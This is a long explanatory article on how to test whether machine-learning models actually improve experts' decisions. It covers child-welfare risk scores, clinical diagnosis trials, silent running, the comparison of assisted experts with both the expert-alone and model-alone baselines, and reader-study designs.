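# How experts can test whether a machine-learning model improves their decisions

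## Why a model's accuracy does not show that it helps

Doctors, judges and social workers now use machine-learning models to help them make serious decisions about other people. These models are computer programs that use patterns in past cases to predict something about a new one, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a defendant on bail will fail to appear in court. Usually a person reads the model's output and then makes the decision.

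A model's accuracy is the share of cases on which its output is right. It does not measure the quality of the expert's decision, which is what matters to a patient or a defendant. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the clinical studies and concluded that benefit "cannot be inferred from model accuracy alone". The direct test is to compare the decisions experts make with the model's output to those they make without it.

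### A risk score for child-welfare screeners

In the United States, teachers, doctors and neighbours report suspected child abuse to a local agency, where social workers decide whether to investigate. They call this screening a referral in or out. In one Colorado county, a team spends five to ten minutes on each referral, mostly reviewing the details, and decides in the last minute or two. The county was introducing a model that gives each referral a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a higher predicted chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. The model uses 461 pieces of information, including ages, past referrals and earlier dealings with the courts.

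Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, worked with 19 of the county's social workers and supervisors over a year. They first split the 19 into three teams and gave each team seven to nine real past referrals with the model's scores. When a score contradicted a team's intuition, the team tended to disregard it. The researchers asked one team whether a score had made them reconsider, and they said it had not, though they were surprised it was so low. Another team said a surprisingly high score had made them go back to the family's history. All three teams had reservations about using the model, and one said they did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly.

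In a more formal study, thirteen screeners then worked through written cases with the score and with Sibyl, a set of screens that show, among other things, which facts raised or lowered the score. Across 73 case analyses, they reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" only 15.6% of the time. When asked what had made them trust the model more or less, screeners who trusted it at least moderately most often said that the score agreed with their own intuition (10 answers).

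Ten answers is a small number, but people in other professions behave similarly. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental-health professionals and psychology students advice from a mock AI system. The participants trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their first diagnosis. Dutch police officers did the same with a mock crime-prediction system in the experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’*.

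The Sibyl study could not show whether the screeners were right to trust the scores they trusted, because its cases had no real outcomes to check decisions against. To protect families' privacy, the researchers had paired real descriptions of suspected abuse with artificial case data. Two of the same researchers later argued, in Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, that formal user studies are not enough to show real-world benefit.

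### Why agreement is poor evidence

If a team wants to screen out a referral and the model gives it a low score, the family gets the same decision it would have got without the model. A matching score may reassure an unsure team or save it time, but a model can change decisions mainly when its score conflicts with the expert's judgment, and those are the cases in which the screeners were most inclined to ignore it.

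How often an expert agrees with a model is also a poor measure of the model's accuracy. If the expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *a*, the model does so with probability *b*, and their errors are unrelated, the probability that both are right or both are wrong is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). An expert who is right 70% of the time will then agree with an 80%-accurate model on 62% of cases and with a 60%-accurate model on 54%. The 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement, which is hard to notice over a few weeks of work.

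In practice, a model and its user often make related errors, and then their agreement can be misleading. If a model learned from the same kind of records that a screener reads, both may misjudge the same kind of family and so agree. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, created this situation in a laboratory. Their 46 participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, then heard the opinion of one of four computer-generated advisers. The task kept participants' accuracy at about 70%. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, because it tended to repeat the participant's mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time, because it usually disagreed when the participant was wrong.

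The second adviser is clearly the better choice. Participants who learned after each trial whether they had been right gave higher trust ratings to the accurate advisers. Those who got no feedback gave higher ratings to the advisers who agreed with them. Accuracy made no detectable difference to this second group's ratings, though it had a weak effect on how far they shifted their answers. Child-welfare screeners are closer to the group without feedback, because the event the score predicts may be two years away and the agency does not investigate the referrals it screens out.

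In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with a model that combined a prediction from photographs with one from the car's specifications. People followed the model more often when they could see that the two predictions matched, although the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the predictions matched.

Another problem with asking experts how much they trust a model is that their answers may not show how much they rely on it. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Workload or time pressure can change how much people rely on a model without changing how much they trust it.

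### From the model's output to the outcome

A model helps someone only if an expert reads its output and uses it to make a decision that improves what happens to that person. Accuracy measures only how often the output is correct, so an accurate model can still fail to help, because the expert may not use the output or the decision may not improve the outcome.

An expert may ignore good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked doctors to diagnose difficult kidney cases. They then showed some of the doctors a suggestion from OpenAI's language model GPT-5 and let them revise their answers. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Rejecting correct advice in this way is called under-reliance, and experience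 does not always prevent it. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had people judge how well tutors praised their students. Experienced tutors often overrode correct advice, while people who had never tutored followed it more consistently and gained more from it.

An expert may also over-rely on the model, which means following it when it is wrong and the expert alone would have been right. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a working system would have, so the experiment shows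 that radiologists can be misled but does not measure how often this happens in practice. In the kidney trial, only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

A study that measures only an early step of a decision may also miss damage at a later one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors sorted breast images into standard categories of suspicion and then chose how to manage the patient. When the AI estimate was wrong, many still picked the right category, but in 19.4% of those cases they changed the patient's management to fit the estimate.

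A third possibility is that the advice is right but the expert already knew it. A model can be highly accurate on cases that nobody gets wrong, where it adds nothing. The risk is greatest when the model and the expert use the same information, as with the similar 1-to-20 score in Grimon and Mills (2025), *Better Together?*, which was based on records that the social workers could already open. Such a score may still help, because a team with ten minutes may overlook something in a long file. But somebody has to check whether the team would have made the same decision without it.

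Finally, the advice may change a decision without changing the outcome. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 colonoscopies in which software that marks suspicious spots on the video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people went on to develop cancer. In child protection, Grimon and Mills note that an investigation would not help every child at high risk.

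### Three systems and their errors

An accurate model can fail to improve decisions for many reasons, so a test has to examine three sets of decisions. The **expert alone** decides without seeing the model's output, while the **assisted expert** sees it before deciding. The **model alone** is the decision that follows if somebody simply acts on the output, for instance by investigating every referral that scores above 15.

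Counting errors also requires a **reference standard**, which is whatever the researchers use to settle which decision was right. It may be a laboratory test, later events or a panel's verdict. A **miss** (or false negative) is a case that, by this standard, needed action and did not get it, such as an abused child whose referral the team screened out. A **false alarm** (or false positive) is a case that got action without needing it, such as an investigation of a family with no abuse. A miss can leave a child suffering or, in extreme cases, lead to the child's death, and a false alarm can cause a family lasting distress and damage a parent's career.

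The counts below are invented. They describe 200 referrals, 40 of which involve real abuse according to the reference standard.

| | Abuse, investigated | Abuse, not investigated (miss) | No abuse, investigated (false alarm) | No abuse, not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 26 | 14 | 40 | 120 |
| Assisted expert | 28 | 12 | 40 | 120 |
| Model alone | 32 | 8 | 24 | 136 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of cases needing action in which action is taken. Here it is 65% (26 of 40) for the expert alone, 70% for the expert with the model and 80% for the model alone. **Specificity** is the share of cases not needing action that are left alone. It is 75% (120 of 160) for the expert, with or without the model, and 85% for the model alone. Overall accuracy is 84% for the model alone and 73% for the expert alone, but giving the expert the model raises the expert's accuracy by only one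 percentage point, to 74%.

Overall accuracy can also hide missed cases. A rule of never investigating anyone would be right about all 160 families without abuse, making it 80% accurate, better than the expert, but it would miss every abused child. This is why researchers report sensitivity and specificity separately. Sánchez reports a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% for a warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and because most patients do not have sepsis, about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

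Real trials have produced results similar to the invented ones. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, doctors working through written cases scored 74% with their usual resources and 76% when they also had GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The benefit was larger in the kidney trial, where doctors alone got 37.2% of answers right, assisted doctors 57.5% and GPT-5 alone 77.1%. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those using their usual resources scored 75%. Clinicians with AI scored 82% when they gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone scored 90%, though the difference between it and the assisted clinicians could have been due to chance. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

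A model's high score on its own does not show that it should decide by itself. Written cases are tidier than real ones, and in some fields the law does not allow a model to decide, as Grimon and Mills found in child protection. Measuring the model alone is still useful because it shows how much of its good advice is not reflected in the final decision.

### Two ways to compare

One way to compare the expert alone with the assisted expert is a **paired comparison**, in which each case is decided twice, once without the model and once with it. Both sets of decisions concern the same cases, so neither set can look better because its cases were easier.

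The other way is **random assignment**, in which chance determines which cases, or which experts, get the model. Without it, screeners might open the score only for the hardest referrals, which would make the model seem to worsen decisions. With random assignment, the two groups differ at the start only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how much that luck is likely to matter. They usually express this as a 95% **confidence interval**, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. In the GPT-4 trial, the doctors with the model scored 2 points higher after statistical adjustment, with an interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. That result is compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit, or slight harm.

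The kidney trial allows both comparisons, and they give different estimates of how much the model helped. Bentegeac and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors to work without GPT-5 and 53 to work with it. The unassisted doctors got 37.2% of answers right, and the assisted doctors did about 20 points better. But the assisted doctors also recorded an answer before they saw each suggestion, and only 25.4% of those first answers were right, so they gained about 32 points over their own first attempts. Their first answers may have been worse than the unassisted doctors' answers because they put less effort into answers they knew they could revise, or because the two groups differed by chance. The published figures are not enough to determine the reason.

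## Choosing what to compare before the study starts

As the kidney trial shows, a model's apparent benefit can depend on the baseline. Researchers who choose the baseline after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the model look better. They can do the same with the outcome, the kind of case and the size of gain that counts as success, so they should write down all four choices before they collect any decisions.

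### What to write down

A plan for testing the child-welfare score might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Choice | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to investigate a new referral, at the end of the team's usual discussion |
| Users | Screeners who already do this job, after two weeks of practice with the score |
| Baseline | The same screeners with their usual records and time, but no score |
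| Outcome | Misses and false alarms, according to a panel that reviews each family a year later |
| Loss ratio | A false alarm is one fifth as bad as a miss |
| Smallest gain worth having | The equivalent of 5 fewer misses per 1,000 referrals |
| Result that leads to rejection | A smaller gain than that, or no score for more than 5% of referrals |

The decision has to be specific, because a model's usefulness can depend on when it is used. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, recommend stating which patients the model is for, at what stage of their care, what it predicts and how far ahead. They cite an early version of a sepsis-warning model from the medical-records company Epic. Its **AUROC** was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a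 higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the researchers left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47. The model was probably relying on signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis, which would not help a doctor who did not yet suspect it. In a similar check, the AUROC of an updated version fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

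The plan should also state what people will do with the model's output. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates the use of a model from the clinician's decision and from the treatment that follows, because clinicians may modify a recommendation and their decisions might not be carried out. In a study of "using the score", every screener might be required to read the score, or screeners might only have the option to open it. These are different tests and may give different results.

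The study's participants should resemble the people who will work with the model. In a review of 420 papers on people working with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, tended to benefit less than other participants. The baseline should be realistic too. If screeners normally consult a supervisor and the study forbids it, the model may appear to help only because it replaces the supervisor.

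The **loss ratio** is how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. It is a judgment about harm to children and families, so no experiment can determine it, and the people responsible for the service have to decide it.

A real gain can still be too small to justify the cost of the software and training. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026, *From prediction to practice*) tested whether a model could reduce missed MRI appointments at a Zurich hospital by identifying patients for staff to phone. They planned the study to be large enough to detect a reduction of one missed appointment a week. If a model is meant to save time, the plan can instead set the largest loss of quality the team would accept, known as a non-inferiority margin.

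The last entry is the result that would make the team abandon the model. The team can agree on this more easily before anyone has spent a year installing the system. Some conditions can be purely practical. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends suspending a system when the data it needs are unavailable or its performance falls outside limits set in advance.

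### Running the model silently first

The first step is to run the model on live cases and record its outputs without showing them to the people making the decisions. This is **silent running**, which hospitals also call a silent trial or shadow mode. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for doing this in pathology departments. The developers freeze the model so it cannot change during the test, then connect it to the hospital's incoming data. Doctors work as usual, so the model's mistakes cannot affect patients.

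Silent running records the expert-alone and model-alone decisions on the same live cases. It also reveals practical problems, such as data that arrive too late, cases where the model produces no output, or more alerts than anyone could read.

Models often do worse on live cases than on the past cases their developers used. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in silent running. If the hospital had gone straight to live use, doctors would have received predictions no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all shifted. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases.

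The drop is usually smaller. McMahon and colleagues ran their appointment model silently for 13 months, on 5,882 appointments, and its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. One of its most useful predictors had been whether the reason for the appointment was left blank. It was blank for about 13–15% of appointments in 2015–2019, but only 5–6% by the time staff began phoning patients. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026). Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed events and false flags, was 0.92 for detecting current side effects in past notes and 0.72 over three months of silent running on 884 new notes. The second score also covers how well the system judged the cause of each event and how certain the doctor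 was of it, so not all of the gap is a decline.

There is no standard way to run a silent trial. Campanella and colleagues cite a recent review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. In an older review of models that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate, *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. More recently, a London children's hospital ran a model that predicts length of stay for six months and 1,052 admissions, as its developers report in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, looked for studies of what happens to medical AI after development and found only 18 that met their criteria.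 They describe the evidence from silent testing as still "conceptually unsettled". A team therefore has to decide how long to run its own trial, and it is sensible to base this on how many disagreements between expert and model it needs to see rather than on a number of weeks.

A silent test cannot show what people will do with the advice, or whether acting on it will help. After the silent test in Zurich, staff phoned 274 patients whom the model had flagged and did not phone 460 similar patients. The phoned group missed 21.9% of their appointments and the other group missed 22.0%, partly because 116 of the 274 did not pick up. Patients who answered missed fewer appointments than those who did not (18.4% against 26.7%), but people who answer their phones may be more reliable anyway.

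Some technical faults also appear only in live use. The Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health tested an AI system that warns clinicians about possible errors during a visit. Its developers report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) that observers in the clinics found a problem earlier testing had not revealed: slow computers often delayed the warnings. Penda also ran the system for clinicians in the comparison group without showing them the warnings, so that it could identify which of their visits would have triggered one and compare those with similar visits in the group that had the AI.

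### How much could the model add?

Silent running can also show the most a model could help. Suppose the county runs its model silently on 1,000 referrals, and the model and the screeners disagree on 80 of them. Investigating is a yes-or-no decision, so exactly one side is right in each disagreement. If advice that matches a screener's decision never changes it, the model cannot raise accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, even if it is right in all 80 disagreements.

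Suppose the reference standard shows that the model was right in 48 of the disagreements and the screeners in 32. Screeners who followed the model in exactly those 48 cases would make 48 more correct decisions in 1,000, a gain of 4.8 percentage points, which is the most the advice could add. Screeners who always followed the model would gain the same 48 but lose the 32 they had right, for a net gain of 16, or 1.6 points. The model alone is therefore 1.6 points more accurate than the expert alone.

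Real screeners will follow some share *g* of the good advice and some share *b* of the bad, for a net gain of 48*g* − 32*b* correct decisions. A screener who follows 75% of the good advice and 25% of the bad gains 36 − 8 = 28, or 2.8 points, which beats both the expert alone and the model alone. A screener who tosses a coin over every disagreement gains 24 − 16 = 8, or 0.8 points. That screener can't tell good advice from bad but still does better than the expert alone, because the model is right in more than half of the disagreements.

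These figures treat misses and false alarms as equally bad. Suppose the disagreements break down like this:

| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Screener's errors that the model would have avoided | 8 | 40 |
| New errors that the model would have made | 20 | 12 |
| Net change from always following the model | +12 | −28 |

Always following the model would still raise accuracy by 1.6 points, but it would leave 12 more abused children without an investigation. Under the plan's loss ratio, the 28 fewer false alarms would offset only 5.6 of those 12 misses, so the county would be worse off by the equivalent of 6.4 misses. Always following the model would be better only if a false alarm were more than 12/28, or about 43%, as bad as a miss, so a team that chose the ratio after seeing this table would in effect be choosing which option won.

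The model might still be worth showing to screeners. Perfect use of its advice would avoid 8 misses and 40 false alarms, together equivalent to 16 misses, well above the 5 that the plan requires. If perfect use could avoid the equivalent of only 3 misses, the county could drop the model without asking anyone to use it.

### Why the assisted expert should beat both alternatives

The coin-tossing screener is the main reason to use two baselines. A study that compares the assisted expert only with the expert alone would count that screener as a success, although the county would have made more correct decisions by acting on the model's output directly.

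Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that if an organisation could use either the expert alone or the model alone, it should keep the combination only if it beats both. Let *T* be the score of the assisted expert's decision on a case, *H* the score of the expert alone and *A* the score of the model alone. The combination passes if

average of (*T* − *H*) > *d*₁ and average of (*T* − *A*) > *d*₂,

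where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the smallest gains worth having. The two can differ. Keeping an expert on every case is expensive, so an organisation might ask for a larger gain over the model alone.

Khosravi and Huo applied this test to two published studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI support. One study used chest X-rays, and the other used images of possible melanoma, a skin cancer. Clinicians and models each gave a probability *p* that the patient had the condition and received a score of 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the patient had it and 0 if not. For example, a doctor who gives a probability of 80% scores 0.96 if the patient has the condition.

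In all six settings, which together included 8,723 judgments, clinicians with AI support scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the model alone. For melanoma, AI support raised the clinicians' average score by 0.084 but left it 0.021 below the model's. When the AI also explained its advice, the gain was 0.071 and the shortfall was 0.033.

Some of the differences could be due to chance. Two of the four gains on chest X-rays are too small to distinguish from zero, and the 0.021 shortfall for melanoma is slightly less than twice its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a figure. The other five shortfalls are all more than twice their standard errors. The scoring also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so a hospital that considers one worse than the other might rank the three differently.

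An expert and a model together can outperform either one alone. On a coding benchmark designed to test collaboration, an AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, programmers alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%. The result shows that a model that is nearly useless by itself can still be a valuable assistant. A hospital that looked only at such a model's solo score would reject it.

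### Measuring the baselines on a limited budget

After a model goes live, an organisation sees only the decisions experts make with the model's help. To find out what an expert would have decided alone, the organisation has to **replay** some cases, for instance by giving a referral to another screener who has not seen the score. This takes expert time. Replaying the model alone often takes almost no extra computing because the software has already stored its output, but a coding agent may need hours of computing to redo a task.

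Khosravi and Huo worked out which cases to replay when the budget does not cover them all. The organisation first runs a small pilot in which it observes all three decisions on every case. It uses the pilot to set two probabilities for each later case, one for replaying the expert alone and one for replaying the model alone. Apart from upper and lower limits, each probability is proportional to

√(*w* × *s* / *c*) / *m*.

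Here *s* is how badly the pilot data predict the baseline's result on that kind of case, and *c* is the cost of the replay. A case that costs four times as much to replay is half as likely to be replayed. The margin *m* is how much the assisted expert's gain over that baseline seems to exceed the required gain. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of cases required. The weight *w* sets how money is divided between the two baselines, and a computer searches for the weights that make the harder of the two comparisons as easy as possible to settle.

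The organisation then uses these probabilities to choose at random which cases to replay. For a case that isn't replayed, it uses the predicted baseline result. For a case that is, it measures the prediction's error, divides it by the case's probability of replay, and corrects the prediction by that amount. If one case in five is replayed, each correction counts five times, because it represents the replayed case and four similar ones that weren't replayed. This keeps the estimate right on average even if the pilot's predictions are poor.

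In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, this rule led to the correct conclusion, that the combination beat both baselines, 77.1% of the time, compared with 65.1% for a standard method that ignores the margins. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, the new rule did worse, at 39.1% against 44.4%. Khosravi and Huo also tried it on data adapted from the chest X-ray study. With a fifth of the full replay budget, its typical error was 0.0104, against 0.0157 for the standard method. The gain being measured was only about 0.01, so that budget was too small however the cases were chosen.

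### What reviews of many experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the analysis of 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite, was the first large check of both baselines. It combined results published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments that used different scales. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

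The result depended on whether people or the AI were better on their own. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team's experiments show both patterns with an AI that was 73% accurate. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better to let the AI decide. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. The arithmetic of the 80 disagreements explains part of the shortfall when the AI is better. People who follow a better model only some of the time, with little ability to tell when it is right, will end up somewhere between their own accuracy and the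 model's.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers' 2026 review covers generative AI and found similar results, though it shares almost no studies with the first. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for and read the papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may contain errors. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments measured the AI alone. An organisation therefore cannot use most of the research on whether AI helps people to work out whether it needs the people.

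The experiments may also have made people look worse at using AI than they would become with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers as they went along. In those 10, people and AI together did slightly better than whichever was better alone, and in the rest they did slightly worse. The difference between the two groups of papers was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. No experiment had varied feedback on purpose, so something else about those 10 studies could explain the difference.

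The plan's entry on users should say how soon they will learn whether the model was right. If doctors will find out within days, a study should let them practise with feedback first. Child-welfare screeners rarely get such feedback, so a study that gave them instant answers would probably overstate how well they will use the model's score.

### When one baseline is enough

One objection to the two-baseline rule is that the model often can't be used alone, either because the law forbids it, as in child protection, or because the public would not accept it. Vaccaro and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a comparison with the human alone can be the useful one where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If nobody could act on the model's output without an expert, the county is choosing between screeners with the score and screeners without it, and needs only the expert-alone baseline.

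The model-alone figure also needs careful interpretation because a model can depend on the experts it appears to outperform. The early Epic model did worse than guessing when researchers excluded predictions made after doctors had started to act. Yang and colleagues also cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays, in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without test results or notes, came close to the published performance of models that used the full record. If a hospital removed doctors from the early stages of care, such a model would lose much of the information behind its score.

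One baseline can also be enough when both alternatives are available. If silent running has firmly established that the model alone is better than the expert alone, an assisted expert who beats the model alone must also beat the expert alone. The team can then spend its whole budget on comparing the assisted expert with the stronger baseline. It has to apply the loss ratio before deciding which baseline is stronger. In the county's example, the model alone is more accurate, but the expert alone is better once a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm. If the assisted expert clearly fails against either available alternative, the combination fails the rule, whatever the result of the other comparison.

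The plan should state whether the model alone is acceptable, and why. Otherwise, a team whose experts perform worse than the model can decide afterwards that the comparison was never relevant.

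## Having experts judge the same cases with and without the model

Silent running shows how much a model could add, but experts have to see its output before researchers can measure how much their decisions actually improve. A **reader study** does this with past cases. Several experts judge the same cases with and without the model, and researchers compare the two sets of decisions. The name comes from radiology, where doctors "read" scans. The study can't harm a patient or a family, because other people have already decided the real cases.

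### Setting up the study

Researchers first choose the cases. They can simply take every case from a certain period that meets rules they wrote in advance, such as all the referrals the county received last March. The model must not have learned from these cases, or it will look better than it is. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advises companies that sell software for spotting abnormalities on scans. It also discourages testing a new version on old test cases, because developers who have seen the earlier results can tune the software to those cases.

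The researchers then set the reference standard. If they use a panel, its members should not also be readers in the study. They should not see the model's output either, because if it sways their judgements, the model will appear to be right more often.

The readers should vary in skill as much as the model's future users do. If the model's score helps new screeners but not veterans, a study of veterans alone would miss the benefit. The FDA warns that a few readers from one clinic may not represent other readers. Before the study begins, readers practise with the model on cases outside the test set.

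Each reader works alone and sees the cases in a different random order, so that fatigue does not always affect the same cases. For each case, the reader records a decision and a confidence rating, and the software records the time. The FDA suggests asking for the yes-or-no decision first and the rating immediately after. The decisions give each reader's sensitivity and specificity, and the ratings give an AUROC. Both are useful because a model may make readers more willing to call a patient sick without making them better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Sensitivity would then rise and specificity would fall, but the AUROC would stay about the same.

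### Showing the output after a first answer

In the **sequential layout**, the expert decides, the software locks that first answer and shows the model's output, and the expert may then give a revised answer. Bentegeac and colleagues used this layout for the assisted doctors in the kidney trial, and another team used it in Nigerian clinics. It saves the experts time because they study each case only once. It also shows which answers the output changed, for better or worse.

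The main weakness of a sequential study is that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it, which psychologists call **anchoring**. If screeners would normally see the score at the start of a discussion, the study may understate both the benefit and the harm of showing it to them. Anchoring may be one reason why clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* performed slightly worse when they gave the first opinion than when the AI gave it.

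This design can also exaggerate the model's benefit, because experts revise their answers after a second look at the case, which may help even without a model. Researchers can check this by giving some experts the extra time without showing them the model's output.

Experts may also put little effort into an answer they know they can change, as the assisted doctors in the kidney trial may have done. The FDA suggests withholding the model's output on a random selection of cases and telling the reader only after the first answer is in, which means any first answer might be final. The selection differs from reader to reader, so every case still gets some assisted readings.

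### Separating the two decisions by several weeks

In the **crossover layout**, each expert judges every case in two separate sessions, once with the model and once without. Half the cases come with the model first:

| | First session | Second session, weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Group A cases | Without the model | With the model |
| Group B cases | With the model | Without the model |

The balance matters because people change between sessions. Suppose a model raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, and practice raises it by another 4 in the second session. On group A cases, the assisted decisions will look 7 points better. On group B cases, they will look 1 point worse, because the unassisted decisions benefited from practice. The average of 7 and −1 is 3, the true effect. If the experts had judged every case without the model first, the measured effect would have been 7 points.

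Balance does not remove the effect of memory. If experts remember enough of the model's advice to keep half its benefit in the second session, their unassisted decisions on group B cases will improve by 1.5 points. The difference on those cases becomes −2.5, and the measured effect is 2.25 instead of 3. Researchers therefore leave a gap, or **washout**, between sessions. The FDA recommends at least four weeks and asks companies that want a different gap to justify it with data.

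In a crossover study, experts have to do all the work twice, and some may drop out before the second session. A doctor may also judge the same scan differently a month later for no particular reason. That variation makes the estimate of the model's effect less precise, so a crossover study may need more cases or readers than a sequential one.

The choice between a sequential and a crossover layout depends partly on how people will use the model. The FDA gives the sequential layout as its example for software that offers a second opinion after an ordinary reading, and the crossover layout for software that is available throughout the reading.

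In a third layout, each expert sees each case only once, with the model for some cases and without it for others, and each case is judged by some experts with the model and by others without it. Experts can't be influenced by remembering their earlier decision on a case, but the decisions being compared come from different people, so the study needs more experts.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

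Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used versions of all three layouts in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their study, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The researchers created four conditions by varying whether a radiologist saw an AI's predictions and whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results.

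| Layout | Radiologists | What each radiologist did |
|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 159 | Judged 60 patients, 15 under each condition |
| Crossover | 33 | Judged 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| Without, then with | 35 | Judged 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it |

The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. It gave the probability that a patient had each finding, such as a cloudy area in the lung. The radiologists gave their own probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. For the reference standard, five chest specialists from another hospital judged every patient using the X-ray and the history, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors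 tend to order it only when a radiologist already suspects something.

The AI alone had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, but on average it did not bring them closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error relative to that verdict by 4.0%. The AI also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

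The average combined gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a low probability, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The AI helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own and hurt those who would have been confident that a finding was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how people combine two sources of evidence:

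log(final odds) = *d* × log(odds from own reading) + *b* × log(*r*).

Odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that the patient does not, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4. The ratio *r* is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. A perfect reasoner sets *b* and *d* to 1 and adjusts *r* for whatever the AI and the radiologist have both noticed. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (*b* was less than *d*) and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading.

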